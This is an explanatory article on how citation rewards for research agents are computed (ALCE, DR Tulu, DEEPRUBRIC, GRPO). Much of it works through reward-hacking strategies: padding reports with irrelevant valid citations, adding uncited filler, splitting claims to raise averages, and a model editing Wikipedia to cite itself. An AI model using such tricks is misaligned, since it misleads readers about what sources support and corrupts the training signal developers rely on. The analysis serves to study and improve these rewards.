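# Rewarding citation accuracy and source attribution in research agents

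## Research agents, citations and rewards

A research agent is a language model that searches for sources, reads them over many steps and then writes a cited answer or report. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Perplexity all offer one, mostly under the name "deep research". Readers need the citations because little else in the text shows what the model found and what it made up. Developers also use them in training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times and receives a numerical score, the reward, for each attempt. Part of that score can depend on whether each cited source exists, is relevant to the sentence that cites it, and supports that sentence. Such a reward might make citations more accurate, but it might also teach the agent to satisfy the checking program even when the citations are inaccurate.

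### From question to cited report

The simplest agent has three actions, which *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) lists as search, fetch and stop. A search returns titles, addresses and short extracts, and a fetch returns the text of one page. The agent repeats these two actions to build up a pool of evidence $\mathcal{D}$. When it stops, it writes the report $r = f_\theta(q, \mathcal{D})$ from the question $q$ and the pool, where $\theta$ denotes the model's weights. The overview in *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) reports that most systems now follow some version of this loop, in which they plan, retrieve, read, update and synthesize.

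Commercial products add more components to it. OpenAI's *Deep research* guide for developers explains that in ChatGPT, a separate model first asks the user clarifying questions and expands the request into a detailed prompt. The research model then starts, and may spend tens of minutes on hundreds of sources, opening pages and searching them for particular words. Anthropic divides the work among several agents. The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents* describes a lead agent that plans, sub-agents that search in parallel, and another sub-agent for citations. When a separate component adds citations to finished text, each citation identifies a page that fits the sentence, which may not be the page the sentence came from.

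Agents cite sources at three levels of detail. Most commercial products cite a link. OpenAI's *Deep research* guide documents an output format in which each citation gives a web address, a page title, and the start and end positions of the part of the answer it is attached to. The reader learns which page to open but not where on the page to look.

Other systems cite a retrieved passage. Anthropic's *Citations* feature splits a plain-text document into sentences and returns the quoted words and their exact position with each claim. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2026) presents an open research agent trained to wrap each claim in a tag with the identifier of a snippet it retrieved. Passages are easier to check than pages, which is partly why *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (Gao, Yen and colleagues, 2023) splits its corpus into 100-word passages.

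The remaining level is the bibliographic reference, which gives the author, title, journal and year, as in a scholarly article or a legal brief. A program can check a snippet identifier against the agent's record of what it retrieved, and it can check a link by trying to open it. To check a reference, someone has to search a catalogue, and a model can write a perfectly formatted reference to a paper that never existed.

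### Existence, relevance and support

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) give every citation three scores, for whether the link opens (existence), whether the page is on the topic of the sentence (relevance), and whether the page backs up the facts in the sentence (support). A citation can pass one of these checks and fail another. Suppose a report contains the sentence "Between 1990 and 2020 Lake Orrin lost 18% of its storage capacity to sediment", and cites a survey by the regional water board.

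Perhaps the water board never made a survey, and the agent invented both the citation and a fluent quotation. The quotation concerns the right lake and contains the right figure, so a checker that sees only the quotation will pass it as relevant and supporting. The problem becomes apparent only when someone tries to find the survey. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) therefore treats this failure separately, and notes that earlier benchmarks for research agents tested support without verifying that the cited web addresses existed.

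In another case, the survey exists and contains the figure, but the agent also cites a page about fishing permits on the lake. This is citation padding. Both links work and the survey fully supports the sentence, so the only failure is that the second citation is irrelevant.

In the last case, the survey exists and covers sediment in Lake Orrin, but it gives the loss as 8%. A reader who only glances at the page won't notice the error. Onweller and colleagues found this pattern to be very common in the 14 models they tested. With GPT-5.4, for example, 100% of the links opened and 93.7% of the pages were relevant, but only 47.7% of the citations passed the factual check. Newer models have since replaced those in the study. The factual check is also strict, failing a citation if the source contradicts the sentence, if the source lacks the fact, or if the judge is uncertain. It also applies a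 citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not have been intended to cover. Even so, the gap is too wide to be explained by the scoring method.

Researchers draw the line between relevance and support in different places. Onweller and colleagues count a page as relevant if it addresses the same topic as the sentence. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), which trains research agents, counts a snippet as relevant if it supports some key points of the sentence, which is already a weak form of support. Two systems with the same relevance score may therefore have met quite different standards.

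### Support and truth

The idea that sources should support a model's answers dates from 2021 and 2022, when people did the checking. At OpenAI, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, gave the language model GPT-3 a text-only browser with a command for quoting from the current page, and had it compose each answer from the quotations it had collected. Paid raters, who could see the quotations, compared about 21,500 pairs of answers, and the team trained a reward model to predict which answer a rater would prefer. *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind's GopherCite, which backed each answer with one verbatim quotation from a page found through Google Search. Raters judged whether each answer was plausible and whether it was supported, and GopherCite's best versions met both criteria on 80% of a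 small set of factual questions and 67% of a set of explanatory ones. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) supplied the definition that later work adopted, "attributable to identified sources".

Under this definition, a sentence $s$ is attributable to a set of passages $P$ if an ordinary hearer would agree to the statement "According to $P$, $s$". The sentence does not have to match the source's wording. In one of the examples, the source gives only George Harrison's date of birth and the month his album *Wonderwall Music* came out, but the claim that he was 25 at the time is still attributable because a hearer can do the subtraction. The sentence must also make sense by itself, so "he was 25 years old" has to become a full statement about Harrison and the album before anyone can apply the test.

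The test does not check whether $P$ is right. Rashkin and colleagues deliberately left this out and assigned source quality to other measures. If the water board misread its instruments, the sentence about Lake Orrin is false even though its source fully supports it.

GopherCite's raters had a stricter rule, under which they could not mark an answer as supported if they happened to know it was false, but the rule did not help much. Menick and colleagues tested the system on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, for example, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. Raters judged 59.3% of its answers supported and plausible. Other raters, who saw the same answers without the quotations but with a list of correct and incorrect replies, judged 22.2% truthful and informative. The underlying model, which cited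 nothing, scored 21.2%.

Careless rating is only part of the problem. Hardly anyone publishes a page saying that Red Bull does not cause wings to grow, so a system has nothing to quote for the true answer but can quote a slogan for the false one. If it must quote in order to score, it does better by giving the false answer. Attention to the quality of sources may reduce the problem. WebGPT, whose raters were instructed to look for trustworthy references, gave true and informative answers to 54% of the TruthfulQA questions, but its base model and rating procedure were different, so the comparison is only suggestive. *Deep research* (2025), an OpenAI page for users updated in September 2026, still advises them to review the underlying sources before relying on a report.

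### What a support checker takes in and returns

Human raters are slow and expensive, and Gao and colleagues add that the raters' judgments are hard for other researchers to reproduce. A training run may need a great many judgments, so developers use a support checker, a model that decides whether a source supports a sentence.

One kind is the entailment classifier, a comparatively small model trained to predict whether one text (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). For citations, the premise is the cited passages joined together, and the hypothesis is the sentence from the report. The classifier that Gao and colleagues used returns 1 if the hypothesis follows and 0 if it does not, without an explanation.

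The other kind is a judge model, a general language model given written grading instructions. One prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* contains the user's question, one statement from the answer and the cited snippet, and the judge returns "Relevant" or "Irrelevant" with a short analysis. Another contains a sentence without a citation, and the judge decides whether it needs one. Shao and colleagues let their judge give half marks for partial support. These written instructions make a judge model more flexible than a classifier, but they also make its verdict depend on the prompt's wording.

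### Policy, rollout, reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, written $\pi_\theta$. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task, including all its searches and the final answer. A reward function gives each rollout $y$ for a question $x$ a number $R(x,y)$, and training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make rollouts with high rewards more probable. The policy receives only the number, without an explanation, so if a citation checker produces it, whatever the checker scores highly becomes more frequent.

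Many of the agents in this field learn by group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The policy produces several rollouts for the same question, and the method compares each reward with the average of the group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $R_i$ is the reward of one rollout, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of all the rewards in its group.

If four rollouts earn rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 1.0, the mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the values of $A_i$ are about −1, −0.33, −0.33 and +1.67. Training makes the last rollout more likely and the other three less likely. In the standard form, every word the policy wrote in a rollout shares the same $A_i$, so a good citation in a poor report becomes less likely along with the rest of that report. If all four rewards are equal, the policy learns nothing from that question.

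Left alone, a policy can drift into strange text that happens to score well. The usual brake is a KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Training then maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model as it stood at the start. The divergence is zero while the two models agree, and it grows as the policy comes to favour text to which the starting model gave a low probability. The number $\beta$ sets the price of departing. Nakano and colleagues used such a penalty to keep WebGPT from over-optimizing its reward model, and Menick and colleagues to stop GopherCite from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. They also tried weaker penalties, and accepted less varied answers in return for more reward.

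Rejection sampling uses the same scores more crudely, by drawing many outputs and discarding most of them. When answering a question, WebGPT wrote up to 64 answers and returned the one its reward model ranked highest. Raters preferred the result to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone achieved 58%. Developers also filter training data this way. Before any reinforcement learning, Shao and colleagues had GPT-5 carry out research tasks as a teacher and kept only the attempts in the right format. They also required the correct answer for short questions, but not for long ones, which had no known correct answer.

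Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing better at what the reward stands for. Shao and colleagues give the example of an agent that copies retrieved text word for word, because a copied sentence easily passes a citation check. Nakano and colleagues imagined a more drastic case, in which a model edits Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking page and then cites it. WebGPT could not do this because its browser could not fill in forms, but Nakano and colleagues expected reinforcement learning to strengthen the behavior in any model that discovered it by chance. A KL penalty slows such discoveries but does not change which behavior the reward favors.

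### Why developers reward citations

A program can check an agent's answer to a question such as "In what year did the treaty come into force?" against an answer key. There is no answer key for a report on how new banking rules may affect capital ratios, and two good reports might have almost no sentences in common. Shao and colleagues point out that such requests leave open what a good response should contain, and that judging a response often requires recent information from outside the model. Developers can have a judge model apply a rubric, a list of written criteria for the question, but a person or a model has to write those criteria, and they may be vague or wrong.

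Every report has citations, whatever its subject, and a checker needs only the sentence and the source. The reward in *DR Tulu* covers existence, relevance and support without a reference answer. Nakano and colleagues had already made this case for human raters, who find it hard to judge whether an arbitrary technical claim is true and much easier to judge whether a given set of sources supports it. The procedure for judging support is also easier to specify, so raters agree more often and the training signal is less noisy.

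The check is easy because it covers only whether the cited passages support the report's statements. A very short report could pass in full while omitting most of what the user wanted to know. Some true statements also have no passage that supports them. Menick and colleagues give the example "No US President was ever an AI researcher", which one would have to verify by going through every president's occupations. And an agent that looks only for support has no reason to mention studies with contrary findings. Nakano and colleagues acknowledged that their procedure encouraged the model to pick references that raters would find convincing, even where those references gave an unfair picture of the evidence. They saw early signs of this in WebGPT, which tended to accept the assumptions in a question, and they expected the problem to get worse with more capable models.

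## What the citation formulas pay for

A support checker judges each sentence against its sources, but reinforcement learning requires a single score for the whole answer. Developers therefore have to choose a formula to combine the judgments, and two formulas that use the same checker can encourage opposite habits. Most of these habits result from the formula alone, so they would appear even if the checker made no mistakes.

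### Recall and precision in ALCE

Many later rewards borrow from ALCE, the benchmark that Gao and colleagues built for scoring cited answers. ALCE splits an answer into sentences $s_1, \dots, s_n$, each with a set of cited passages $C_i$. Let $\phi(\text{premise}, \text{hypothesis})$ be the verdict of its entailment classifier, 1 or 0. A sentence has a citation recall of 1 when it cites something and the cited passages, joined end to end, entail it:

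$$\text{rec}(s_i) = 1 \iff C_i \neq \emptyset \ \text{ and } \ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1.$$

Citation precision applies to each citation $c$ separately. A citation counts only if its sentence is supported, and if it either suffices alone or is needed by the others:

$$\text{prec}(c) = 1 \iff \text{rec}(s_i) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ \big[\phi(c, s_i) = 1 \ \text{ or } \ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}), s_i) = 0\big].$$

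The recall of an answer is the average over its sentences, and its precision is the average over its citations.

Suppose the water board's survey fully supports the sentence about Lake Orrin's lost storage capacity. If the agent cites only the survey, the sentence scores 1 on both recall and precision. If the agent adds the page about fishing permits, recall stays at 1 because the joined text still contains the survey. Precision falls to 1/2 because the permits page doesn't support the sentence on its own, and the survey supports it without the page. A second useless page lowers precision to 1/3, the minimum here, since ALCE allows at most three citations per sentence.

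A reward based on recall alone would therefore not penalize extra sources. It would even encourage the agent to add them, because any of them might contain a detail that the main source lacks.

A second survey that also reports the 18% loss would pass the precision test, since it supports the claim on its own. Gao and colleagues wanted to allow this because human writers often cite several sources for an important claim, and readers may welcome them, for instance in medical advice. The rule works less well when several passages each support part of a sentence, because it wrongly marks some of them as irrelevant.

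Precision also does little to deter excess citations when the agent is unsure of its sources. Suppose it has two passages, one of which supports the sentence, and cannot tell which. If it cites one at random, its expected recall and precision are both 1/2, because a citation in an unsupported sentence scores zero. If it cites both, recall rises to 1 and precision is still 1/2. The agent therefore does better on the two measures combined by citing everything that might help.

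Citation recall and precision are linked, because a citation can count as precise only if its sentence is supported. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT write four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest recall. On a set of ambiguous factual questions, this raised recall from 73.6% to 84.8% and precision from 72.5% to 81.6%. But choosing among four ordinary answers is mild selection, and reinforcement learning can find and reinforce habits that none of the four would show.

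### Adding rewards up instead of averaging them

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, turned ALCE's measures into a training reward. Each supported sentence earns +0.2 and each unsupported one −0.2. Each citation that passes ALCE's precision test earns +0.2, and each one that fails it −0.2. The answer also gains or loses 0.2 for each expected piece of information that it contains or omits. Leaving that last part aside, the citation reward is

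$$R = 0.2\,(S_+ - S_-) + 0.2\,(K_+ - K_-),$$

where $S_+$ and $S_-$ count the supported and unsupported sentences, and $K_+$ and $K_-$ count the citations that pass and fail.

The fine-grained version assigns each sentence's reward to its last token and each citation's reward to its closing bracket, so a bad citation is penalized where the model wrote it.

Because the reward is a sum rather than an average, each sentence with one sufficient source adds 0.4, so a longer answer gets a higher reward. An average would stay at 1 however many such sentences the model added. A second sufficient source for the same sentence adds another 0.2, although it leaves ALCE's precision for that sentence unchanged. Citing two newspapers that print the same agency report would therefore raise the reward more than citing one of them.

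Citing an irrelevant source lowers the reward by 0.2. Writing a sentence that no passage supports lowers it by 0.4 if the model attaches one citation and by 0.2 if it attaches none. Leaving the sentence out has no penalty. If a sentence with one citation has probability $p$ of being supported, its expected reward is $0.4p - 0.4(1-p)$, so it is worth writing when $p$ is above 0.5.

In practice, these incentives could have little effect because Huang and colleagues limited answers to 200 tokens and gave the model only five passages per question. Even so, redundant citations made up 31.58% of the citation errors in 30 answers from their best model. In a typical case, no retrieved passage was relevant, and the model answered from memory but cited passages anyway. The formula penalizes this behavior, so a correct incentive does not guarantee that training removes it.

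### The score for report-writing agents

Research agents write longer texts, in which many sentences need no source. Shao and colleagues designed a citation score for such texts, and *DEEPRUBRIC* adapted it. Both versions of the score begin by dividing the report into claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* treats the text inside each citation tag as a cited claim and text outside the tags as uncited.

For a cited claim, a judge model reads all the cited snippets joined together and rates their support $r$ as full (1), partial (0.5) or absent (0). It then rates the relevance $p$ of the same joined text as 1 or 0. For an uncited claim, the judge decides whether the claim needs a citation. If it does, $r = 0$, and if it does not, $r = 1$. In both cases $p = 1$, since the agent has cited nothing irrelevant. The two ratings combine into an F1 score, their harmonic mean:

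$$f = \frac{2rp}{r + p}, \qquad \text{with } f = 0 \text{ if } r = p = 0.$$

A separate term, here called $V$, covers existence. It is the share of the distinct identifiers in the report that resolve, meaning that they match an entry in the citation store, the record of passages the agent retrieved. A report without citations gets $V = 0$. The complete score is

$$r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,V,$$

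where $\overline{F_1}$ is the average of $f$ over all claims. *DEEPRUBRIC* uses the same weights but a more elaborate version of $V$.

A short report on Lake Orrin might contain five claims:

| Claim | Citation | $r$ | $p$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lake lost 18% of its capacity between 1990 and 2020. | The survey, which supports it | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The loss was fastest in the northern basin, near the river mouth, and slowed after 2010. | The survey, which does not mention the slowdown | 0.5 | 1 | 0.67 |
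| The water board will start dredging next year. | An invented identifier | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The lake supplies three towns. | None, but it needs one | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The causes of the loss are discussed below. | None needed | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average of $f$ is 2.67/5, or 0.533. One of the two identifiers resolves, so $V = 0.5$, and the score is $0.6 \times 0.533 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.52$.

The relevance rating has little effect on this score. Text that supports a claim, even partially, is also relevant to it, so a consistent judge will always give $p = 1$ when $r$ is above zero. When $r$ is zero, $f$ is zero whatever the value of $p$. The rating's only effect is therefore to raise the score for partial support from 0.5 to 0.67.

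*DEEPRUBRIC* also defines partial support generously. Its instructions let the judge give this rating when the snippet supports more than half of the statement, even if a small part contradicts the snippet. A sentence that gets the lake, dates and cause right, but gives a loss of 18% where the survey has 8%, could therefore earn two thirds of the full mark. It would fail the stricter factual check that Onweller and colleagues used.

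### What padding earns

Suppose the agent attaches eight more identifiers to the first claim in the table. All eight are real entries in the citation store, but none is relevant to the lake's capacity. The joined text still includes the survey, so the claim keeps its full mark unless the extra text confuses the judge. ALCE's precision rule would give these nine citations an average of 1/9 if it allowed so many. The formula of Shao and colleagues does not penalize the extra eight, which raise $V$ from 1/2 to 9/10 and the score from 0.52 to 0.68.

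That gain of 0.16 is almost as large as the 0.19 the agent would earn by finding a new source for the claim about the three towns (0.12 from the higher average of $f$ and 0.07 from the extra valid identifier). In a longer report, a new source earns less because each claim has a smaller share of the average, while the effect of padding on $V$ depends only on the number of identifiers. With ten claims and the same two identifiers, the new source would earn 0.13, and padding would still earn 0.16.

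Padding is still not the best way to deal with the invented identifier. If the agent removes only the identifier, $V$ becomes 1 and the score rises to 0.72. If it deletes the whole sentence about dredging, the score is 0.80, and if it finds a passage that supports the sentence, 0.84. The formula ranks the repairs in a sensible order, but padding requires no further search, and the agent can do it without knowing which identifier is wrong. Once every identifier resolves, padding has no effect on this score.

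In *DEEPRUBRIC* it can pay even when every identifier is valid. There, the existence term is

$$R_{\text{fmt}} = v \cdot m \cdot (0.7 + 0.1\,d + 0.2\,n).$$

Here $v$ is the share of identifiers that resolve, and $m$ is the share of cited claims that are long enough to be meaningful (at least 18 characters and four words or similar units). The number $d$ measures how evenly the citations are spread through the text, and $n$ is the number of distinct valid identifiers divided by six, up to a maximum of 1. Adding five valid sources to a report that has only one can therefore raise its citation score by about 0.07, whether or not they support anything. When the example includes the invented identifier and $d$ is held at 0.5, the eight useless identifiers add about 0.19, slightly more than under the original formula.

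These terms have a reasonable purpose, since a report that relies on one source, or has all its citations in one paragraph, is usually poor. But the formula counts sources without checking that each contributes something.

These amounts look small beside the rest of the reward. The citation score makes up only 0.2 of the total in *DEEPRUBRIC*, so a gain of 0.19 becomes less than 0.04. GRPO, however, divides by the standard deviation of the group. Both projects sampled eight rollouts per question. If seven have equal rewards and the eighth is higher by any amount $\delta$, the eighth receives

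$$A = \frac{\tfrac{7}{8}\,\delta}{\tfrac{\sqrt{7}}{8}\,\delta} = \sqrt{7} \approx 2.65,$$

and $\delta$ cancels out. Padding would then be reinforced as strongly as a large improvement in content. Real rollouts also differ in their other rewards, and those differences will often hide the effect of padding. They are less likely to hide it late in training, when the rollouts have become similar.

### Citing less and claiming less

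Rewarding precision alone causes the opposite problem, too few citations. If an answer has ten factual sentences and the agent is certain of only one source, citing only that source gives it 100% precision and 10% recall. Adding a second citation with a 90% chance of being correct would lower its expected precision to 95%. An agent trained only on precision would therefore learn to give only its safest citation.

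Shao and colleagues counter this by penalizing uncited claims that need a source. They also use a separate format reward, 0.3 of which depends on including at least one citation. The penalty depends heavily on which claims the judge thinks need a source. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, the judge requires citations for concrete facts, numbers, comparisons and attributions, but not for introductions, transitions, restatements of the question, or summaries of claims that already have citations.

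Every sentence in those exempt categories gets the full mark of 1. If the agent adds five of them to the report on Lake Orrin, the average of $f$ rises from 0.533 to 0.767 and the score from 0.52 to 0.66, although the report contains no new information. A report with one well-supported fact and twenty sentences of introduction and summary gets a perfect score under the formula of Shao and colleagues. The source count in *DEEPRUBRIC* would lower that score only slightly, to at most 0.93.

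ALCE counts every uncited sentence as unsupported, so a harmless transition lowers recall. Gao and colleagues considered this acceptable because nearly all sentences in their short answers conveyed information. In a long report, the same rule would push an agent to remove transitions or attach needless citations to them.

The formulas also differ when the agent has found no source for a fact. The rewards of Huang and colleagues penalize an irrelevant citation more than a missing one. The formula of Shao and colleagues gives $f = 0$ in both cases, but the irrelevant citation has a small advantage because the judge might accept it by mistake and a valid identifier can improve $V$. The uncited sentence is better for readers because it doesn't falsely suggest that a source supports it.

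Agents can also raise $\overline{F_1}$ by changing where one claim ends and the next begins, because they place the citation tags themselves and so decide how many claims enter the average. With two supported claims and two unsupported ones, $\overline{F_1}$ is 0.5. If the agent splits each supported claim into three shorter ones, the average becomes 6/8, or 0.75. The agent can also merge a doubtful detail into a longer, well-supported claim. Separately, the two would average 0.5, but together they may count as partially supported and score 0.67. The minimum length in *DEEPRUBRIC* prevents only very small fragments, and it affects $R_{\text{fmt}}$, not the F1 average.

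None of these scores measures whether an answer is useful. Gao and colleagues showed this by submitting the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer, with that result as the citation. Citation recall and precision were both 98.7%, but the text contained only 18.9% of the expected answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT. All the training rewards described here therefore combine the citation score with some measure of content. In *DEEPRUBRIC*, a rubric on the content makes up half of the total reward. Such a rubric penalizes a report for omitting an important fact, but not necessarily for adding filler or useless sources when it already covers everything.

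### Limits on the number of citations

Some developers limit the number of citations directly. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) train agents on questions that require several steps of search. Their CaRR reward breaks each question into simple factual statements and has a judge model decide which of them the cited pages support. The judge reads all the cited pages together. Extra pages can't lower the reward unless they confuse the judge, so an agent could cite every page it had seen. To prevent this, the program extracts at most 20 links from an answer.

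The 30-billion-parameter agents cited far fewer pages than the cap allows, averaging between 3.5 and 4.3 on a set of questions they could all finish. An agent with four useful pages could add sixteen useless ones before reaching the cap, and any links beyond it would go uncounted, without a penalty. The low averages suggest that mass citation did not take hold in these training runs, though they don't measure how many of the cited pages were necessary. Two other features of the reward may have helped prevent mass citation: the pool contains only text that the agent retrieved during the rollout, and a wrong answer earns nothing for its citations.

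A fixed cap also suits short answers better than long ones. Twenty links are plenty for a question whose answer is a single name, but a long report may have good reason to cite fifty.

*InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (Su, Guo and colleagues, 2026) instead limits the ratio of citations to sources. Its agents write peer reviews of scientific papers and authors' replies to reviews. The reward penalizes ratios above 3.5 and typically holds the reference list to between two and five papers. If the ratio means in-text citations per listed paper, a review with four references can contain up to 14 citations without penalty. This limit discourages an agent from repeating the same reference after every sentence, but it can also encourage padding the reference list. Eight citations of two papers give a ratio of 4, which incurs the penalty, but adding a third paper and citing it once lowers the ratio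 to 3.

They penalize invented references more strictly than a score based on the share of valid identifiers would. If any listed paper is missing from the agent's search logs, 1.0 is subtracted from the rollout's reward. Adding eight valid references does not reduce that penalty, so it would not produce the gain from 0.5 to 0.9 in the Lake Orrin example. But no part of the reward compares a sentence with the paper it cites, so an agent could satisfy every citation rule by citing five real papers from its search logs that are all irrelevant to the review.

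Limits like these are attractive because a program can apply them with almost no computation. ALCE's rule penalizes each irrelevant source, but it can require seven classifier calls for a sentence with three citations: one for all the passages together, three for the single passages and three for the pairs. The formula of Shao and colleagues needs two calls per cited claim, however many sources the claim has. They scored 256 rollouts in each training step. If every report had 40 claims with three sources each, that would take about 20,000 calls per step, compared with 72,000 under ALCE's rule. Even with two calls per claim, Shao and colleagues found that the citation reward slowed training dramatically. Huang and colleagues used ALCE's rule but replaced its classifier with a smaller one during reinforcement learning to save computation.

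## Sentences that draw on several sources

A good report combines facts from different pages and draws comparisons that no single page contains. A check that compares one sentence with one source can score such writing badly even when every statement in it is correct. Training on that score could teach an agent to restate sources one at a time instead of combining them.

### Five sentences under four rules

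Developers have four main ways of judging a sentence with several citations. In a joined check, the checker decides whether all the cited passages together support the sentence. In a single-citation check, each source has to support the whole sentence on its own. In a removal test, a citation counts only if the remaining sources don't support the sentence. In a fact-by-fact check, the checker splits the sentence into single facts and looks for each one in the joined passages.

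The table gives the verdicts on five examples, assuming a checker that makes no mistakes.

| Text and sources | Joined check | Single-citation check | Removal test | Fact-by-fact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Lake Orrin has lost 18% of its capacity and supplies three towns." One source for each fact | Passes | Both citations fail | Both count | Both facts pass |
| "Lake Orrin has lost 18% of its capacity." Two sources, both with this figure | Passes | Both pass | Neither counts | The fact passes |
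| "Lake Orrin has lost a larger share of its capacity than Lake Venn." One source for each lake | Passes if the checker accepts inferences | Both fail | Both count if the joined check passes | Same as the joined check, since the comparison is a single fact |
| "Most of the region's eight reservoirs have lost over a tenth of their capacity." Six surveys, each of one such reservoir | Passes if the checker accepts inferences | All six fail | None counts | Same as the joined check |
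| Three sentences, each from a different source, with all three citations after the last | Only the last sentence passes | Only the last sentence's source passes | Only the last sentence's source counts | Only facts in the last sentence pass, unless the checker pools citations by paragraph |

An agent can easily avoid some of these failures by splitting the sentence about capacity and towns in two, and by moving each citation in the paragraph to the sentence it supports. Moving the citations also helps readers, so that penalty is easy to defend. The other three examples can't be fixed this way, because the value of each sentence lies in combining its sources.

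### Two sources for one fact

Li and Ng (2024), in *Think&Cite*, describe a system that writes an answer one sentence at a time and searches among possible continuations. Part of the score that guides the search is an F1 of citation recall and precision. Li and Ng take the two measures from ALCE, but their precision rule keeps only the removal test:

$$\text{prec}(c) = 1 \iff \phi(\text{concat}(C_i), s_i) = 1 \ \text{ and } \ \phi(\text{concat}(C_i \setminus \{c\}), s_i) = 0.$$

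Suppose the water board's survey and a university study both give Lake Orrin's loss as 18%, and the sentence cites both. Without the survey, the study still supports the sentence, so the survey scores 0. The study scores 0 for the same reason. Recall is 1, but precision and F1 are both 0. If the agent deletes either citation, all three are 1.

ALCE's rule accepts both sources because it also counts any citation that suffices alone. The two rules differ only in this situation. If the second source is the irrelevant page about fishing permits, both rules give a precision of 1/2, so the stricter rule provides no extra protection against padding.

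*CiteEval* (2025) falls between these two positions. Its instructions allow a judge model to delete a relevant citation as redundant when the others contain enough evidence. Once the judge has deleted one of the two sources, the other is no longer redundant.

Some strictness is defensible, since a second source adds credibility only if it is independent of the first. But none of these rules tests independence. ALCE would accept two reprints of one agency report, and the removal test would reject two surveys by separate teams.

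### Comparisons and summaries

If the sources give losses of 18% for Lake Orrin and 11% for Lake Venn, the comparison in the table is attributable under the definition of Rashkin and colleagues, since an ordinary hearer can compare two numbers. Whether it earns a reward depends on the checker's instructions. The prompt in *DEEPRUBRIC* describes full support as a statement and snippet that are "almost identical", a description that hardly fits an inferred comparison. If the judge follows this wording and rates the comparison as partially supported, it scores 0.67. A report with only the two figures would average 1, and adding the comparison would lower the average to 0.89, so the agent would score higher by leaving the comparison to the reader.

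*CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, more carefully instructs its judge to combine evidence from several sources only without inferring missing premises, and to preserve dates, scale and other conditions. These details can change the verdict. Suppose Lake Orrin's 18% covers thirty years and Lake Venn's 11% covers ten. Lake Orrin has still lost the larger share, but "Lake Orrin is filling with sediment faster" is false, because its average loss is 0.6 percentage points a year, compared with 1.1 for Lake Venn. A checker that accepts any plausible combination of the two passages could accept that sentence.

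Even under ALCE's rule, extra evidence can lower precision when a sentence summarizes several studies. Suppose an agent writes that most of eight reservoirs have lost over a tenth of their capacity, and cites five surveys that each show this loss at a different reservoir. All five are needed to support the claim, so precision is 1. If the agent adds a survey showing the same loss at a sixth reservoir, the evidence is stronger but precision falls to 0, because no survey supports the claim alone and any one can be removed without losing support. The same thing happens within ALCE's limit of three citations. For a claim about most of three reservoirs, two surveys give a precision of 1, and adding a third lowers it to 0.

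In 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang had human raters apply a rule that would avoid this. The rule also accepts a citation that partially supports the sentence, as long as the citations together support it fully and none does so alone, so all six surveys would pass. Gao and colleagues discuss the rule but did not adopt it because no model at the time could reliably recognize partial support, and ChatGPT did poorly when they tried it. Newer judge models may do better, though even people often disagree about what counts as partial support.

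### Splitting a sentence into facts

The fact-by-fact check gives credit for the supported part of a sentence. Wan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning*, apply it to answers about videos, where each citation identifies an audio or visual segment. Their worked example is a sentence stating that a video defines repulsive forces as positive on a graph, with citations to one audio and one visual segment. They split the sentence into two facts: that repulsive forces are positive, and that the video defines a convention. Both segments count for the first fact, but only the audio counts for the second. Recall is therefore 1, and precision is 0.75 because three of the four fact-citation pairs are relevant.

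Precision depends on how the checker assigns citations to facts. In the sentence about Lake Orrin's capacity and towns, each source is relevant to one fact. Precision is 1/2 if both citations come at the end and the checker assigns both to each fact, and 1 if each citation directly follows its fact.

Wan and colleagues examined how common this is in 600 sentences by four models. Of these, 89 had several citations, and 71 of the 89 (79.8%) had them together at the end of the sentence. In all 71, human annotators assigned every citation to every fact. Wan and colleagues conclude that the cited segments usually covered the whole sentence, so the rule was seldom unfair. That may be less true of research reports, where one sentence can combine information from pages on quite different subjects. The count covers only positions within a sentence, so it gives no estimate for paragraphs with all their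 citations at the end.

Splitting a sentence too finely can destroy the meaning that the checker is supposed to test. For example, "Lake Orrin has lost 18%" and "Lake Venn has lost 11%" may both pass while the comparison between them goes unchecked. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tries to prevent this by telling its judge to separate only truly parallel facts and to keep a sentence whole if splitting would damage its meaning. Requiring the model itself to cite very small pieces of text carries a similar risk. Guan (2026) reports in *Attributable by Construction* that, in the experiments in *Are Finer Citations Always Better?* (2026), requiring citations to single sentences made citation quality worse, apparently because a statement often depends on several sentences.

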